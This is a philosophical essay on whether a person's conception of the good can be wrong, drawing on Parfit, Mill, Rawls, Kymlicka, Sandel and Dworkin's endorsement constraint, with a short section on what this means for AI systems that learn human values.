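# Can a person's conception of the good be wrong? Fallible values, endorsement and the learning of human values

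## What a conception of the good is and how it can be mistaken

A conception of the good is a person's more or less ordered view of what makes a life worth living. It includes her aims, her attachments to other people and the ideals by which she judges how her life is going. Political philosophers use the term to distinguish what each person lives for from the rules of justice that people with different lives can share. Most people could state only parts of their conception, but it shows in what they plan for and what they regret.

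The philosopher John Rawls (1985), in *Justice As Fairness*, wrote that citizens have a capacity "to form, to revise, and rationally to pursue" a conception of the good. On his account, this conception normally includes final ends, which a person wants for their own sake, as well as attachments to people and loyalties to groups. It also includes a religious, philosophical or moral view of our relation to the world, which explains why the ends and attachments matter. These parts depend on one another, so a missionary who loses her faith may no longer see the point of her work, even though the work itself hasn't changed.

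Conceptions of the good usually change slowly but sometimes change suddenly, and Rawls noted that after a sudden change people tend to say they are no longer the same person. But someone can give up one way of life for another without having been wrong before. Rawls deliberately left open whether any conception of the good is true, because he wanted principles of justice that people of different faiths could accept. Still, people who revise their values often say they had been wrong, and liberals such as Will Kymlicka, whose views *The Problem with Liberalism* summarizes, argue that we should be free to revise our values because we have an interest in leading a good life. What could it mean for a conception of the good to be wrong?

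To prefer one thing to another is to want it more, or to be disposed to choose it. An endorsement is a person's own judgment that something in her life is valuable. A smoker can prefer the next cigarette to going without, yet not endorse smoking. Preference also differs from enjoyment. The British philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, recalled that Freud, near death, refused painkillers because he preferred thinking in torment to a confused euphoria.

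### Three mistakes in one life

Helen, an invented lawyer, has spent twenty-five years pursuing professional status. She wanted to become a partner in her firm, then to run a department, then to be well known among other lawyers, and she let most of her friendships lapse on the way. At fifty she says that she got it wrong, which could mean several things.

She may have been wrong about the facts. Perhaps she believed that partnership would make her happy. Krieger and Sheldon (2015), in *What Makes Lawyers Happy?*, surveyed several thousand lawyers in four American states and found little support for that belief. In firms of more than fifteen lawyers, junior partners earned about 62 percent more than senior associates, who rank just below them, yet junior partners scored 4.72 on a combined measure of mood and life satisfaction and senior associates scored 4.69. Income correlated only weakly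 with well-being, at about 0.2 (1 would be a perfect correlation), while internal motivation, roughly finding the work interesting or meaningful, correlated at above 0.5. The pattern was nearly the same for lawyers in prestigious posts and lawyers in public service, so income was not noticeably more closely tied to happiness for people who had pursued money and rank than for anyone else.

The survey does not prove that promotion fails to make lawyers happier, since it compared different people at one time and did not follow anyone through a promotion. Junior associates, the lowest rank, scored well below senior associates, at 4.13. *Lawyers’ Satisfaction and the Making of Lawyers’ Careers* (2023) reports that three in four young lawyers are at least moderately content to have entered the profession, and that partnership and income are among the influences on satisfaction. Satisfaction with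 a career is not the same as happiness with a life, so these findings may both be true. Helen's belief was not silly, but evidence could overturn it.

In the *Treatise of Human Nature*, the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume allowed only two senses in which a passion can be unreasonable. Either it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, or the person acting on it chooses means that will not achieve her end. If Helen sought happiness through partnership, she may have chosen poor means. She would make the first kind of mistake if she valued her standing because she thought her firm promoted people on merit, when it actually promoted them on connections. That mistake would affect one of her ends, but the false belief would still be an ordinary one about the world. If a passion has neither fault, Hume thought we could neither justify nor condemn it by reason.

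Findings about happiness are irrelevant, though, if Helen wanted partnership for the status itself, or thought she did. Suppose she grew up in an ambitious family, with a judge for a mother, and notices at fifty that praise from other lawyers means little to her, while the afternoons she spends teaching trainees are the part of the job she would keep. Then she has been wrong about what she cares about. *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* starts from people's remarks about such mistakes. One person, for example, pursued something for years and now considers it "more a social script than my own values". The essay proposes that people hold beliefs about their own values and correct these as they correct other beliefs, with feelings of reward as part of the evidence.

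In the essay's example, a diner enjoys a dish of escamoles, learns that it consists of ant larvae, and feels disgust. On reflection he discounts the disgust, because an automatic aversion to eating insects would produce it whatever he valued. Helen could likewise discount her pleasure at each promotion as relief at not having disappointed her mother. The idea is attractive, but the everyday remarks are weak evidence for it, because a person whose values had simply drifted might well tell the same story of having found herself. On this account, Helen has misread her own values, which is different from having bad ones.

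Helen might instead have neither fault. She knows how law firms work and what promotion brings, and she correctly believes that status matters to her more than anything else. She gets it and enjoys it, but at fifty she concludes that rank among lawyers was not worth living for. If she is right, her earlier mistake was about what is worth caring about, and it is much harder to say what makes that a mistake.

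### What would make an aim mistaken

On one view, a person's conception of the good cannot be mistaken, because her good consists in getting what she actually wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* traces the popularity of this view to economics, since choices can be observed but pleasure is hard to measure. The crudest version, which counts only the desires of the moment, has terrible implications. The entry describes a boy who is so furious at his mother for forbidding him to go to a nightclub that he holds a gun to his own head and wants to pull the trigger. This version implies that pulling it would be good for him.

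Defenders therefore count desires across a whole life, but simply adding them up also causes problems. Parfit imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but leaves its user every morning with an intense desire for another dose, which is free and always available. If fulfilling more desires makes a life better, then getting you addicted would improve your life. To avoid this result, Parfit proposed counting only desires about one's life as a whole, or about some large part of it. Helen's craving for the next title can then still be criticised, since it might clash with what she wants her life to look like. But if she wanted her life to be about status, then on this view status was good for her, and her verdict at fifty expresses a new desire without correcting the old one.

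Theories of idealized preference are based on what Helen would want under better conditions, such as full information and clear reasoning. Her devotion to status was a mistake if she would have dropped it had she been better informed. Her ends can be mistaken as well as her means, since vivid knowledge of other lives might change what she wants for its own sake. As Parfit stressed, the information includes only facts that are not themselves about value, so it can't include the claim that status is worthless. If Helen knew everything else and still wanted status above all, these theories imply that status would be best for her. Rawls imagined a man who wants to spend his life counting blades of grass, and Parfit added that the man knows he could make great progress in applied mathematics. If he still prefers to count, this kind of theory implies that counting could be the better life for him.

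Anyone who finds that hard to believe is close to accepting an objective list theory, which holds that some things are good or bad for people whatever they want. Parfit's sample list includes knowledge, the development of one's abilities, being a good parent and the awareness of true beauty. On such a view, Helen went wrong because professional rank does not belong on the list, or because it counts for much less than the friendships she gave up for it. A desire theorist says that lies are bad for Helen because she does not want people to lie to her, whereas a list theorist says that she has reason not to want it because lies are bad for her. A person can therefore embrace a way of life completely and still lead a poor one, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007) openly accepts.

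List theorists can rely only on considered judgment to decide what belongs on the list, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on well-being replies that the same is true of hedonists and desire theorists. Critics also call such lists élitist, because they credit people with goods that those people neither enjoy nor want. One reply is that a theory can be élitist and true. Another is that a theory of well-being does not by itself permit anyone to do anything, so one can think that Helen wasted twenty-five years and that nobody had the right to stop her.

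There may be no correct conception of the good. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Error-theory and fictionalism* describes J. L. Mackie's error theory, which holds that moral claims are meant to describe objective values and are all false because no such values exist. Mackie was writing about morality, but anyone who accepts his reasoning would find it hard to exempt claims about what is worth spending a life on. If that reasoning is right, Helen was mistaken at thirty to think status worth a life and is equally mistaken at fifty about friendship, so her change of mind brought her no closer to a correct view.

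Expressivists also do without objective values, but they take value judgments to express attitudes instead of describing facts, and they can make better sense of her doubts. Egan, in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error*, examines their most promising account of error: a judgment is mistaken if it is unstable, meaning that some improvement in the person's outlook would lead her to abandon it. Helen's faith in status counts as mistaken on this account if a little more experience or imagination would have shaken it. The account has trouble with convictions that no improvement would dislodge. Helen can say that her neighbour has such a conviction and is wrong, because she rejects the neighbour's attitude, but she cannot say the same about her own. Egan concludes that on this account I cannot be fundamentally wrong about morality, though other people can. Philosophers dispute the argument,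 but if it works, and carries over from morality to personal values, the account leaves out the kind of error people seem to fear when they wonder whether their whole life has been a mistake.

All of these views allow Helen to be wrong about what partnership brings and what she cares about. The actual-desire view allows no other kind of error. Idealized preferences and expressivism also allow her to be wrong about her ends, by the standards of some improved version of herself. Only the objective list allows her to be wrong even if that improved version would agree with her.

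### Where people properly differ

The objective list is one form of realism about value, the view that things have value independently of anyone's attitude to them. Realism can look absurd when applied to personal ideals. Kirwin (2023), in *Value Realism and Idiosyncrasy*, quotes Thomas Nagel, himself a realist about much else, as saying that one would have to be "dotty" to be a realist about the pursuits we choose for ourselves. She also discusses Mark Schroeder's example of Ronnie, who loves dancing and so has a reason to go to a party, and Bradley, who hates dancing and so has a reason to stay away. Neither has misjudged the value of dancing. Much the same seems true of choosing a career or a husband. Realists therefore have to explain why sensible people find value in different things, and why nobody minds that they do.

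Kirwin replies that there are many real values and that each person is equipped to see only some of them. She imagines a professor's study where a janitor notices a banana skin in the paper bin, a botanist notices a rare orchid on the windowsill, and a detective sees a possible crime scene. All of these things are really there. Similarly, someone with no ear for classical music misses a value but is not wrong about it, just as a colour-blind person is not mistaken about colour. Nor does liking one flavour of ice cream commit anyone to the claim that it is better than the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on perfectionism reaches a similar conclusion without comparing valuing to seeing. If friendship and understanding are both good and neither outranks the other, then lives that combine them in different proportions can be equally worth leading.

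Kirwin argues only that differences between people don't disprove realism, not that realism is true, and she seems to establish this. Her reply also narrows what people can be mistaken about. If Helen merely never saw the appeal of gardening, she made no error. But besides overlooking friendship, she judged that status was worth giving up her friends for. That judgment is a comparison, and Kirwin grants that many comparisons have a right answer.

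A change of values may also be for the worse. Kirwin describes coming to like Rothko's paintings as finally seeing a depth that had been there all along, which is how Helen would describe her own change. But Kirwin has also lost patience with the art-house films she loved in her twenties, and she counts this as a loss of sight, since the films are as good as they ever were. At fifty, Helen cannot tell from her sense of having woken up whether she has seen through professional status or is tired and no longer able to see what was fine in work done at the top of her profession.

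### Acting on someone else's good

This uncertainty matters in practice when someone has to act for another's good, as parents and doctors do. It also arises in value learning, which means building AI systems that infer what people value from evidence such as their choices, instead of pursuing a goal their designers fixed in advance. Engineers commonly represent what the system infers as a reward function, a formula that assigns a number to each outcome or action, with higher numbers for what the person wants. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), much work on aligning AI with human aims assumes that such a function models human preferences well and that a system can then optimize it.

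If such a system had worked for Helen when she was forty, it would have inferred from her choices that promotions should get high numbers and dinners with friends low ones, and it would have been right about her preferences. With its help, she would have reached the top sooner and with fewer friends. If she was mistaken about what is worth caring about, then the better the system learned what she wanted, the more it would have harmed her. If it had instead ignored her wants and followed the judgment of someone wiser, it would have cleared her calendar and filled it with dinners. She would have sat through them seeing no point in being there, and it is hard to call that a good life for her either. If a person's values can be wrong, her current wants are a poor guide to her good, but replacing her judgment with someone else's also seems to miss it.

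## The liberal argument from fallible values to freedom to revise them

Liberals propose to leave the judgment with Helen and to make sure that she can change it. Their reasoning, which Will Kymlicka has put most directly, is short:

1. A person's interest is in leading a life that is good, which may not be the life she now believes to be good.
2. Her beliefs about what makes a life good may be mistaken.
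3. So she needs freedom and information, in order to examine those beliefs and change them.

People rely on the premise that their values can be mistaken whenever they deliberate, even though it can seem to invite others to overrule them. When Helen was thirty and wondering whether to stay in the law, she wanted to know which career was good, not which one she believed to be good. At fifty, she thinks she served her interests badly for twenty-five years, not that they used to lie in status and have since changed.

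If Helen's good were getting what she actually wants, she would still need good information, but she would have less reason to want the freedom to question her final ends. The argument is therefore strongest for people who think final ends can be wrong.

### Mill's experiments in living

In *On Liberty*, John Stuart Mill (1859) argued that anyone who silences an opinion because he is sure it is false assumes that he cannot be wrong. Mill accepted that governments, like everyone else, have to act on their best judgment. But he thought we may rely on a belief only while others are free to attack it, because our only ground for relying on it is that it has survived their attacks. He applied the same reasoning to ways of life. As long as people are imperfect, he wanted "different experiments of living", so that practice would show what each way of life is worth.

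Mill gave three reasons why a person should not simply follow custom. First, earlier generations may have had too narrow an experience, or misinterpreted it. Second, they may have interpreted it correctly but arrived at customs that do not suit her. Third, even if a custom is good and suits her, following it merely because it is the custom does not exercise her powers of judgment and choice, which Mill thought grow only with use, like muscles. This third reason would hold even if custom were infallible, so Mill did not base his case only on the possibility of error.

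A life is a poor experiment in some ways, because nobody can run it twice and Helen needed twenty-five years to get a result. The trainees who watched her may be best placed to learn from it. Mill partly had this in mind, since he thought a few people's experiments could improve everyone's practice. But this mainly gives Helen's neighbours a reason to want her to be free. It gives Helen a weaker reason, unless she can learn from other people's lives while she still has time to change her own.

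### Rawls, Kymlicka and the power to revise

In the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) asked which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their social position, talents or conception of the good. He called this imagined situation the original position. People in it know that they will have ends they care about deeply, but they do not regard themselves as permanently bound to any particular ends. Their highest-order interest is in how social institutions shape all their other interests, and they give first priority to the liberty to revise their final ends. So once their society can secure the basic liberties, they would refuse to trade any of those liberties for higher incomes.

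In *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority*, a 1981 lecture, Rawls gave three grounds for liberty of conscience, one of which does not involve error. It assumes that people's religious and moral views are fixed. A representative choosing principles for someone in the original position cannot know whether she belongs to the majority faith. If he let the majority restrict other faiths, he would be gambling with her deepest convictions, and Rawls thought that anyone willing to do that does not know what a religious conviction is. So even a believer who is certain she is right has a reason to want liberty of conscience.

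Rawls then argued that the power to revise our way of life is a means to our good, because there is "no guarantee" that our present one is the most rational for us. Using that power requires the liberty to make mistakes. Finally, some people want to understand why their ends are good, and for them, affirming those ends for reasons is part of their conception of the good. They may well still affirm the tradition they were raised in.

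The power to revise also makes people answerable for their ends. Kymlicka (1989), in *Liberal Individualism and Liberal Neutrality*, considers people who prefer champagne to beer and so get less out of an equal share of resources. Rawls would not compensate them, because he refused to see citizens as "passive carriers of desires" and held that they can adjust their aims to what they can reasonably expect. This is fair enough for a taste for champagne, but more troubling for someone very poor, whose modest wishes may be adaptive preferences, lowered to fit her limited options.

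Kymlicka derived two preconditions of a good life from the argument. First, people must have the resources and liberties to live "in accordance with their beliefs about value", which he calls leading a life from the inside. He thinks a person's life does not go better when others impose values she doesn't endorse. Second, people must be free to question those beliefs, using "whatever information, examples, and arguments our culture can provide". A society could meet the first condition but not the second. For example, people in a village may all be free to live by the local faith but have little chance of finding out that they are wrong, because they cannot get books about any other faith.

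One objection in *Liberal Multiculturalism Reconsidered* is that Kymlicka's words "our culture" set a weaker requirement than Rawls and Dworkin do, although he cites both in support. The objection seems fair, because a culture's own arguments are least likely to expose the mistakes that everyone in it shares. Peetush (2003), in *Kymlicka, Multiculturalism, and Non-Western Nations*, explains that Kymlicka brings in culture because choosing requires options, and a culture both supplies them and makes them meaningful. That is a reason to make sure people have a culture of their own, but it doesn't explain why they should look only to that culture when they examine their values.

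### Buchanan on resources for ends one does not yet have

Rawls supposed that people in the original position would want a large share of primary goods, his term for things that are useful for a wide range of ends: basic liberties, freedom of movement and occupation, positions of responsibility, income and wealth, and the social conditions of self-respect. Critics such as Adina Schwartz objected that this list is not neutral. Someone who believes that wealth corrupts, for example, does not want more of it.

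Buchanan (1975), in *Revisability and Rational Choice*, defended Rawls by arguing, roughly, that a person formed her present ends with limited information and, if she is rational, recognizes that she may come to have good reason to change them. So she has an interest in being able to revise her ends intelligently and pursue the new ones, as well as an interest in pursuing her present ones. Because she cannot tell in advance what the new ends will be, she has reason to want resources that serve many different ends, even if her present ones require few resources. Callan (2016) similarly describes primary goods as sustaining our ability to choose our ends and to revise them if we come to think them mistaken.

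A nun who has vowed poverty has no use for savings or qualifications while her faith lasts. If she loses it at forty, she will need somewhere to live, a way to earn money and the legal right to leave. Buchanan distinguished his argument from Mill's because it doesn't assume utilitarianism or that people are pursuing their own happiness. It therefore applies to the nun even if she cares only about God and the poor, since she could still be wrong about how to live.

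The argument gives the nun a reason to keep a way back, but other reasons may outweigh it. Part of the point of a vow is to give up the way back, so a nun who keeps a flat in town in case she leaves has arguably not taken one. Marriage is similar. Buchanan's reasoning is more convincing for a representative in the original position, who doesn't know whether he is acting for a nun, than for the nun herself. It is also a better argument for liberty and schooling than for wealth, since she would need enough money to start again but not as much as she could get.

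### Why fallibility alone does not lead to liberty

The argument so far does not rule out giving Helen a guardian. If she may be wrong about what is good for her, and what matters is that her life should be good, perhaps someone who knows better should decide for her. Parents reason this way about small children, and so did churches that punished heresy. Those churches accepted that a person's real interest could differ from what she believed it to be, and concluded that error about it was too dangerous to permit. Mill drew a similar conclusion about children and, notoriously, about whole peoples he called barbarians. He excluded both from his principle of liberty, and thought despotism over those peoples legitimate as long as it improved them. He held that the principle does not apply until people can improve through free and equal discussion.

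So Mill relied on a further premise, that people who are free and informed correct more mistakes about the good than they make. This is hard to test, because there is no agreed measure of which changes are improvements, and people can stop recognizing a value as well as come to recognize one. Kymlicka expects that under freedom "satisfying and valuable ways of life will tend to drive out" the worthless ones. But he concedes that liberals have not properly defended their faith that churches, clubs, arguments and examples will bring this about.

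Even if people do learn, a guardian might learn faster, so the liberal has to add that nobody likely to get the power to guide others would do better. Mill argued that ordinary people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can, and that when the public interferes in someone's private life, it usually interferes in the wrong place. This is plausible about whether teaching suits Helen better than running a department, but much less plausible about the effects of smoking, which her doctor knows more about than she does. Mill's experiments in living provide a better reason to distrust guardians. When one person gets it wrong, she can discover her mistake from others who live differently, but when a guardian gets it wrong for everybody, nobody is left living differently for comparison.

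Kymlicka's own argument is against guidance by the state. He asks governments not to justify what they do by ranking some ways of life above others. He does not ask them to affect all ways of life equally, which he thinks is impossible if people are free to choose between them. If citizens settled such a ranking by public debate, the state might make it harder for people who argue badly to keep up their way of life. Recent immigrants and groups the majority had long excluded would have to defend themselves by standards that other people had set. A minority that prefers to win converts slowly would have to persuade the majority at once, and would be tempted to describe its practices in terms the majority found acceptable. Officials insulated from the voters might judge more fairly, but they would be hard to hold to account, and a prejudiced majority could choose prejudiced officials.

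These are good reasons, but they depend on how institutions behave, and Kymlicka says that he cannot supply the systematic comparison a proper defence would need. He also accepts that pressure sometimes works. A government may briefly push people towards something valuable, and they may take it up for the wrong reasons but later see the point of it. The added premises, together with the thought that people gain little from a life they do not endorse, support a strong presumption against forcing a way of life on adults. They do much less to rule out compulsory music lessons at school, or a friend telling Helen bluntly that she is wasting her life, which Helen has reason to welcome if she knows she may be wrong.

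### Ends that a person discovers

Communitarianism began as a critical reaction to *A Theory of Justice*, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Communitarianism* (2001). Michael Sandel, one of its leading figures, argued in *The Procedural Republic and the Unencumbered Self* (1984) that Rawls presupposes an "unencumbered self", a person who is always distinct from the values she has. No commitment could define her so completely that she could not understand herself without it. Sandel thinks many people do have such defining commitments, as members of a family, a people or a republic. They discover these commitments in learning who they are, rather than choosing them. He argues that a person incapable of such attachments would be "wholly without character, without moral depth".

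On this view, a rabbi's daughter who wonders whether to go on keeping the Sabbath is asking what her identity requires of her, so a list of other ways to spend Saturday would not help her.

Rawls could reply that the original position was never meant to describe human beings. In the 1981 lecture he called the parties in it "artificial agents who inhabit a construction". This is only a partial answer, because he also wrote that free persons conceive of themselves as able to revise their final ends, and that does seem to be about people. Kymlicka's reply goes further. The rabbi's daughter can question a commitment without setting aside all her commitments at once. She can compare her present life with one in which she would have different ends, and judge the Sabbath by other things she cares about. Sandel himself grants nearly all that Kymlicka needs when he says that he can reflect on his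 history and gain some distance from it, though the distance is "always precarious and provisional".

Sandel's appeal to discovery even supports the argument from fallibility, because a person who thinks she has discovered something can be wrong about it, whereas a bare choice is neither true nor false. For example, the rabbi's daughter may believe the Sabbath is part of who she is because her family has always told her so.

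His objection is stronger against the claim that she has an interest in revising her values. If giving up her faith would make her a different person, it is unclear whose life would be improved. Some converts say that the earlier life was their own and they were living it badly, while others say that a different person lived it. No theory of the self has settled which group is right. Barman and Panda (2025) side with Rawls against Sandel in *Reassessing the Self*, but they still describe the disagreement about the self as fundamental.

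### Lives that nobody has examined

Other critics are liberals themselves. In *Value Pluralism, Autonomy and Toleration*, Weinstock distinguishes autonomy liberals, who want the state to protect people's ability to choose and revise their way of life, from toleration liberals such as William Galston. Galston treats autonomy as one value among many. He thinks a life of deference to authority and tradition can be as good as a self-directed one, even if the person living it has never examined it.

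The two sides disagree most sharply about children. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the United States Supreme Court let Amish parents, whose Christian community keeps apart from much of modern life, take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Toleration liberals tend to support such rights as long as members can leave the community. Autonomy liberals tend to oppose them, because a child who has never seen another way of life as a real option will find it hard to tell if her own is a mistake.

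Fallibility shows only that the Amish may be wrong. If they are right, the power to revise their values doesn't benefit them and may do them considerable harm, because once a school has taught their children to see farming and worship as one option among several, the children can no longer live that life without questioning it. David Johnston, whom a reviewer quotes in *Liberalism and Pluralism*, observes that "some people just do not want to be personally autonomous". Rawls answered that they need not be. He said that people who take their ends on faith "are not to be criticized for this", and he wanted them to have the freedom whether or not they used it. This answers the objection for contented adults, but not for the fourteen-year-old, who needs an education before she can use the freedom.

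Weinstock has a better reply to Galston's suggestion that some real goods depend on illusion, so that a community can be mistaken about religion and still live well. Weinstock points out that only an outside theorist can take this view, because believers think their faith is true and value truth as much as anyone. If so, the Amish accept the opening premise of the liberal argument, because they too want the life that really is good. But they may think that scripture and the elders are the surest guide to it and that high school is the worst. The liberal then has to rely on the premise about who knows better, which the Amish reject. Weinstock also argues that valuing anything requires some autonomy. That may well be right, but the amount could be small, and a person could reach it by accepting, without coercion, what her parents taught her.

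Peetush raises a related objection on behalf of communities that do not treat certain commitments as matters of choice. Many Aboriginal peoples in North America regard the land as part of what they are; he quotes a Blackfoot chief who refused to sell it because "we cannot sell the lives of men and animals". Kymlicka would protect a minority culture against the decisions of the larger society, but would not help it stop its own members from questioning its traditions, since he values culture for the choices it makes possible. Peetush replies that this theory gives liberals no reason to protect a culture organized around something other than choice. He seems right about Kymlicka's reasons, but the practical conflict may be smaller than he suggests. A rule that nobody may sell the land restricts what members can do with it but leaves them free to doubt the belief behind it. The serious conflict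 is with communities that punish doubt, and Peetush insists on distinguishing oppressive communities from those that are merely not liberal.

### Revisability for citizens only

Rawls increasingly avoided resting liberty on any claim about how people should live. In 1981 he said that his conception of the person describes how citizens are to think of themselves in political life, and warned against taking it for "an ideal for personal life". *Political Liberalism* (1993) develops what Forst, in *Political Liberalism: A Kantian View*, describes as a freestanding conception of justice, one whose validity does not depend on any wider religious or philosophical doctrine. A believer may hold that her faith is beyond question and inseparable from who she is. As a citizen, she has to accept only that the law will treat everyone, including her, as able to change. Converts keep the same public identity,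 including what they own and what they owe. Rawls's example was Saul of Tarsus, who became Paul the Apostle on the road to Damascus.

Under this version, Sandel's encumbered citizens and the Amish have to accept much less. Kymlicka objected that political and personal life cannot be kept separate, because a legal right to change one's religion also protects a believer's children when they leave her congregation. If she thinks her faith is beyond question, she will see that protection as a loss and want to know why she should accept it.

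Rawls's answer was that people of irreconcilable faiths can cooperate with mutual respect only on terms that all of them can accept. But the Ottoman Empire's millet system kept peace between faiths in a different way. Each recognized religious community largely governed its own members and could punish dissent among them, while leaving the other communities alone. To explain why a member should also be free to leave, Rawls has to appeal to her standing as a citizen who can revise her ends, and the strict believer doubts that this matters. Kymlicka can at least argue with the believer about her own good, by pointing out that she too wants to live well and might be wrong about how, but he then gives up the neutrality Rawls wanted. On Rawls's political account, Helen keeps all her rights if she leaves her firm at fifty, and the state takes no view on whether she was wrong to want status.

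## Dworkin's endorsement constraint and the case against it

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin wanted liberals to say more than this about how people should live. He based liberal politics on a view of what makes a life good. That view includes the endorsement constraint, which holds that nothing makes a person's life better in itself unless she endorses it. He presented it in his Tanner Lectures, *Foundations of Liberal Equality* (1990), and a shortened version of the lectures appeared in his book *Sovereign Virtue* (2000). Clayton notes in *The Resources of Liberal Equality* that Dworkin's defence of liberalism in *Sovereign Virtue* appeals to a controversial "challenge" model of living well.

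The arguments from fallibility needed extra premises about how little guardians know and how majorities misuse power. If the constraint is true, liberals can do without those premises, because even a guardian who knew everything could not improve Helen's life by making her live differently while she saw no value in the change. But this answer raises a problem that Rawls wanted to avoid. In *Liberal Equality*, Clayton (2013) objects to Dworkin's later book *Justice for Hedgehogs* that if political principles depend on an account of living well, they threaten the political autonomy of citizens who reject that account.

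### What a person wants and what she should want

Dworkin distinguished two kinds of interest. A person has a volitional interest in something because she wants it, and a critical interest in what she would be mistaken not to want. Dworkin wanted to sail well, and sailing well was good for him because he wanted it, but he didn't think he would have missed anything important if he had never been interested in boats. He also wanted to be close to his children, but he thought this mattered whether he wanted it or not, and that his life would have been worse if he hadn't cared about it.

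The distinction also separates two kinds of paternalism. A seat belt law serves drivers' volitional interests, because nearly all of them already want to survive the journey. A law that forced unbelievers to go to church for the good of their souls would be meant to serve their critical interests, against their own convictions. Dworkin directed the constraint at this second kind. As Wilkinson (2003) explains in *Against Dworkin's Endorsement Constraint*, Dworkin argued that such paternalism defeats itself, because people have to endorse their lives to benefit.

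Helen wanted promotion, so she had a volitional interest in it, and she got it. At fifty, she is worried because she thinks she had a critical interest in friendship all along and neglected it. Dworkin could agree with her, since he accepted that people misjudge their critical interests. But he denied that anyone else can serve those interests by overriding their judgment.

### Impact and challenge

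Dworkin based the constraint on a contrast between two models of a good life. On the impact model, as Metapsychology's *Dworkin and His Critics* summarizes it, a life is good to the degree that it makes the world better. Alexander Fleming's life was a great success by this standard because he discovered penicillin. His own opinion of his work hardly matters, since penicillin would have saved just as many people if he had thought it worthless.

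The impact model does not easily account for much of what people care about. Someone who learns the cello in middle age and plays it only at home, for example, has changed almost nothing outside her own life. The model is also of little help in judging whether a life is good for the person living it. Arneson (1999), in *Human Flourishing Versus Desire Satisfaction*, points out that a perfectly moral and altruistic life could still be hell to live, with one terrible headache after another and an agonizing early death.

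On the challenge model, a good life has the value of a skilful performance. Dworkin compared it to an elegant dive, which is worth doing even though it leaves no lasting trace, and to climbing Everest, which is worth doing even though it doesn't improve the mountain. Sládeček (2021), in *Perfectionism and Endorsement Constraint*, traces the idea to Aristotle, for whom living well includes responding with good judgment to one's circumstances, such as one's talents and the time and culture one is born into.

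This helps explain why endorsement might be necessary. If a grandmaster whispers the moves to a beginner through an earpiece, the beginner may reach a winning position, but she has not played well. Similarly, someone who kneels in church only to avoid a fine is not worshipping. Force can produce the outward part of a good life, but not what makes it valuable. And if part of the challenge is to work out what is worth doing, a guardian who works it out for Helen takes that part away from her. Dworkin applied this even to gentle guidance, and denied that a life goes better when others have "narrowed, simplified and bowdlerized" it in advance.

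The argument still has a gap, because a performance can require skill and intention without requiring the performer to judge it valuable. A diver can execute a perfect dive for the prize money while thinking that diving is silly. Dworkin could answer that she is living badly even if she dives well, because giving your best years to something you think pointless is a poor response to having a life. That seems right about a career. It is less convincing about good health or a friend's loyalty, which seem to make a life better even though they are not performances.

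### Endorsement as a bonus or a condition

Dworkin's own example was a misanthrope whom other people love deeply, though he thinks their love is worthless. *From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism* (2026) explains that on the additive view, their love already makes his life better, and valuing it would make his life better still. On the constitutive view, which Dworkin preferred, their love is not good for him in itself until he endorses it. The constraint applies only to what is good in itself, so their love can still be useful to him, for instance if someone brings him soup when he is ill.

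The Canadian philosopher Thomas Hurka distinguished two versions of the endorsement claim. On the strong version, which amounts to the constitutive view, an activity has no value without endorsement. On the weak version, it has less value without endorsement. A simple algebraic reconstruction, which none of these philosophers used, shows how the views differ. Let *v* be the worth of some part of a person's life apart from her attitude to it, and let *e* be 1 if she endorses it and 0 if she does not. Let *b* be a bonus for endorsement and *d* the fraction of the worth that remains without endorsement.

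- Additive view: benefit = *v* + *b* × *e*
- Constitutive view: benefit = *v* × *e*
- Hurka's weak version: benefit = *v* if she endorses it, and *d* × *v* if she does not

Suppose a guardian forces Helen, at forty, into a life of friendship and teaching. That life is worth 10, but she does not endorse it. Left alone, she would choose a life of professional status, worth 4, and endorse it. Let the bonus be 2 and the remaining fraction one half.

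| View | Forced life | Chosen life |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 10 | 4 + 2 = 6 |
| Constitutive | 0 | 4 |
| Hurka's weak version | 5 | 4 |

The guardian improves Helen's life on the additive view and on the weak version, but leaves her with nothing on the constitutive view. The numbers are arbitrary, and if her chosen life were worth 6, it would be the better life on the weak version too. On the constitutive view, however, she would get nothing from the forced life, however much it was worth.

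The constitutive formula also makes endorsement necessary for a benefit but not sufficient. If professional status is worth nothing, Helen does not benefit from it, however wholeheartedly she endorses it. Hurka complained that the endorsement argument for neutrality assumes that people left to themselves "will always choose what is best". Dworkin does not need that assumption, because he can agree that Helen chose badly and still hold that a better life would not have benefited her while she rejected it.

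At forty, then, Helen may be in a bad position. She would not benefit from friendship, because she sees no value in it, or from status, because it has none. Her life can improve only if she comes to see the value of something valuable, so anyone who cares about her has a reason to argue with her. Her critical interest must therefore be in both having friends and valuing them, since friendship alone would not benefit her.

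### Work that its maker disowned

Hurka argues that only the strong version can support state neutrality, because on the weak version a forced activity may be worth more than a chosen one even after the discount. He then argues that the strong version is absurd, since it implies that an activity loses all its value if the person doing it doesn't believe it is good. Sládeček illustrates this with Kafka, Wittgenstein and the painter Francis Bacon, who all kept work from the public because they were dissatisfied with it, though much of it is extraordinary.

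These examples don't refute Dworkin. *The Trial* can be a great novel without having made Kafka's life any better, and the constraint concerns only how good his life was. Kafka also cared enormously about writing, so he endorsed the activity even though he judged that his own work fell short. A counterexample would need someone who did something excellent but saw no point in doing it.

The first part of the objection is more successful, and Hurka could have taken it further, because even the strong version does not support neutrality. Hurka considers pastimes with no value. On the constitutive formula, endorsing such a pastime adds nothing to a person's life, so banning it takes nothing away. Sládeček replies that the person loses a pleasure and will resent the loss, and that pleasure may well be a human good. This is a good reply, but it works only if the pleasure has some value, in which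 case the pastime was not worthless.

Hurka also considers pursuits that are bad in themselves. The state could forbid the worst of ten options and leave people free to choose among the other nine. Someone who moves from an evil pursuit to a merely worthless one is better off even if she does not endorse it, because she has escaped something bad. The constraint limits only what can count as a benefit, so liberals cannot use it to object to such a ban. Hurka thinks they miss this because they have a "sunnier picture of human options", in which some choices are better than others but none are evil.

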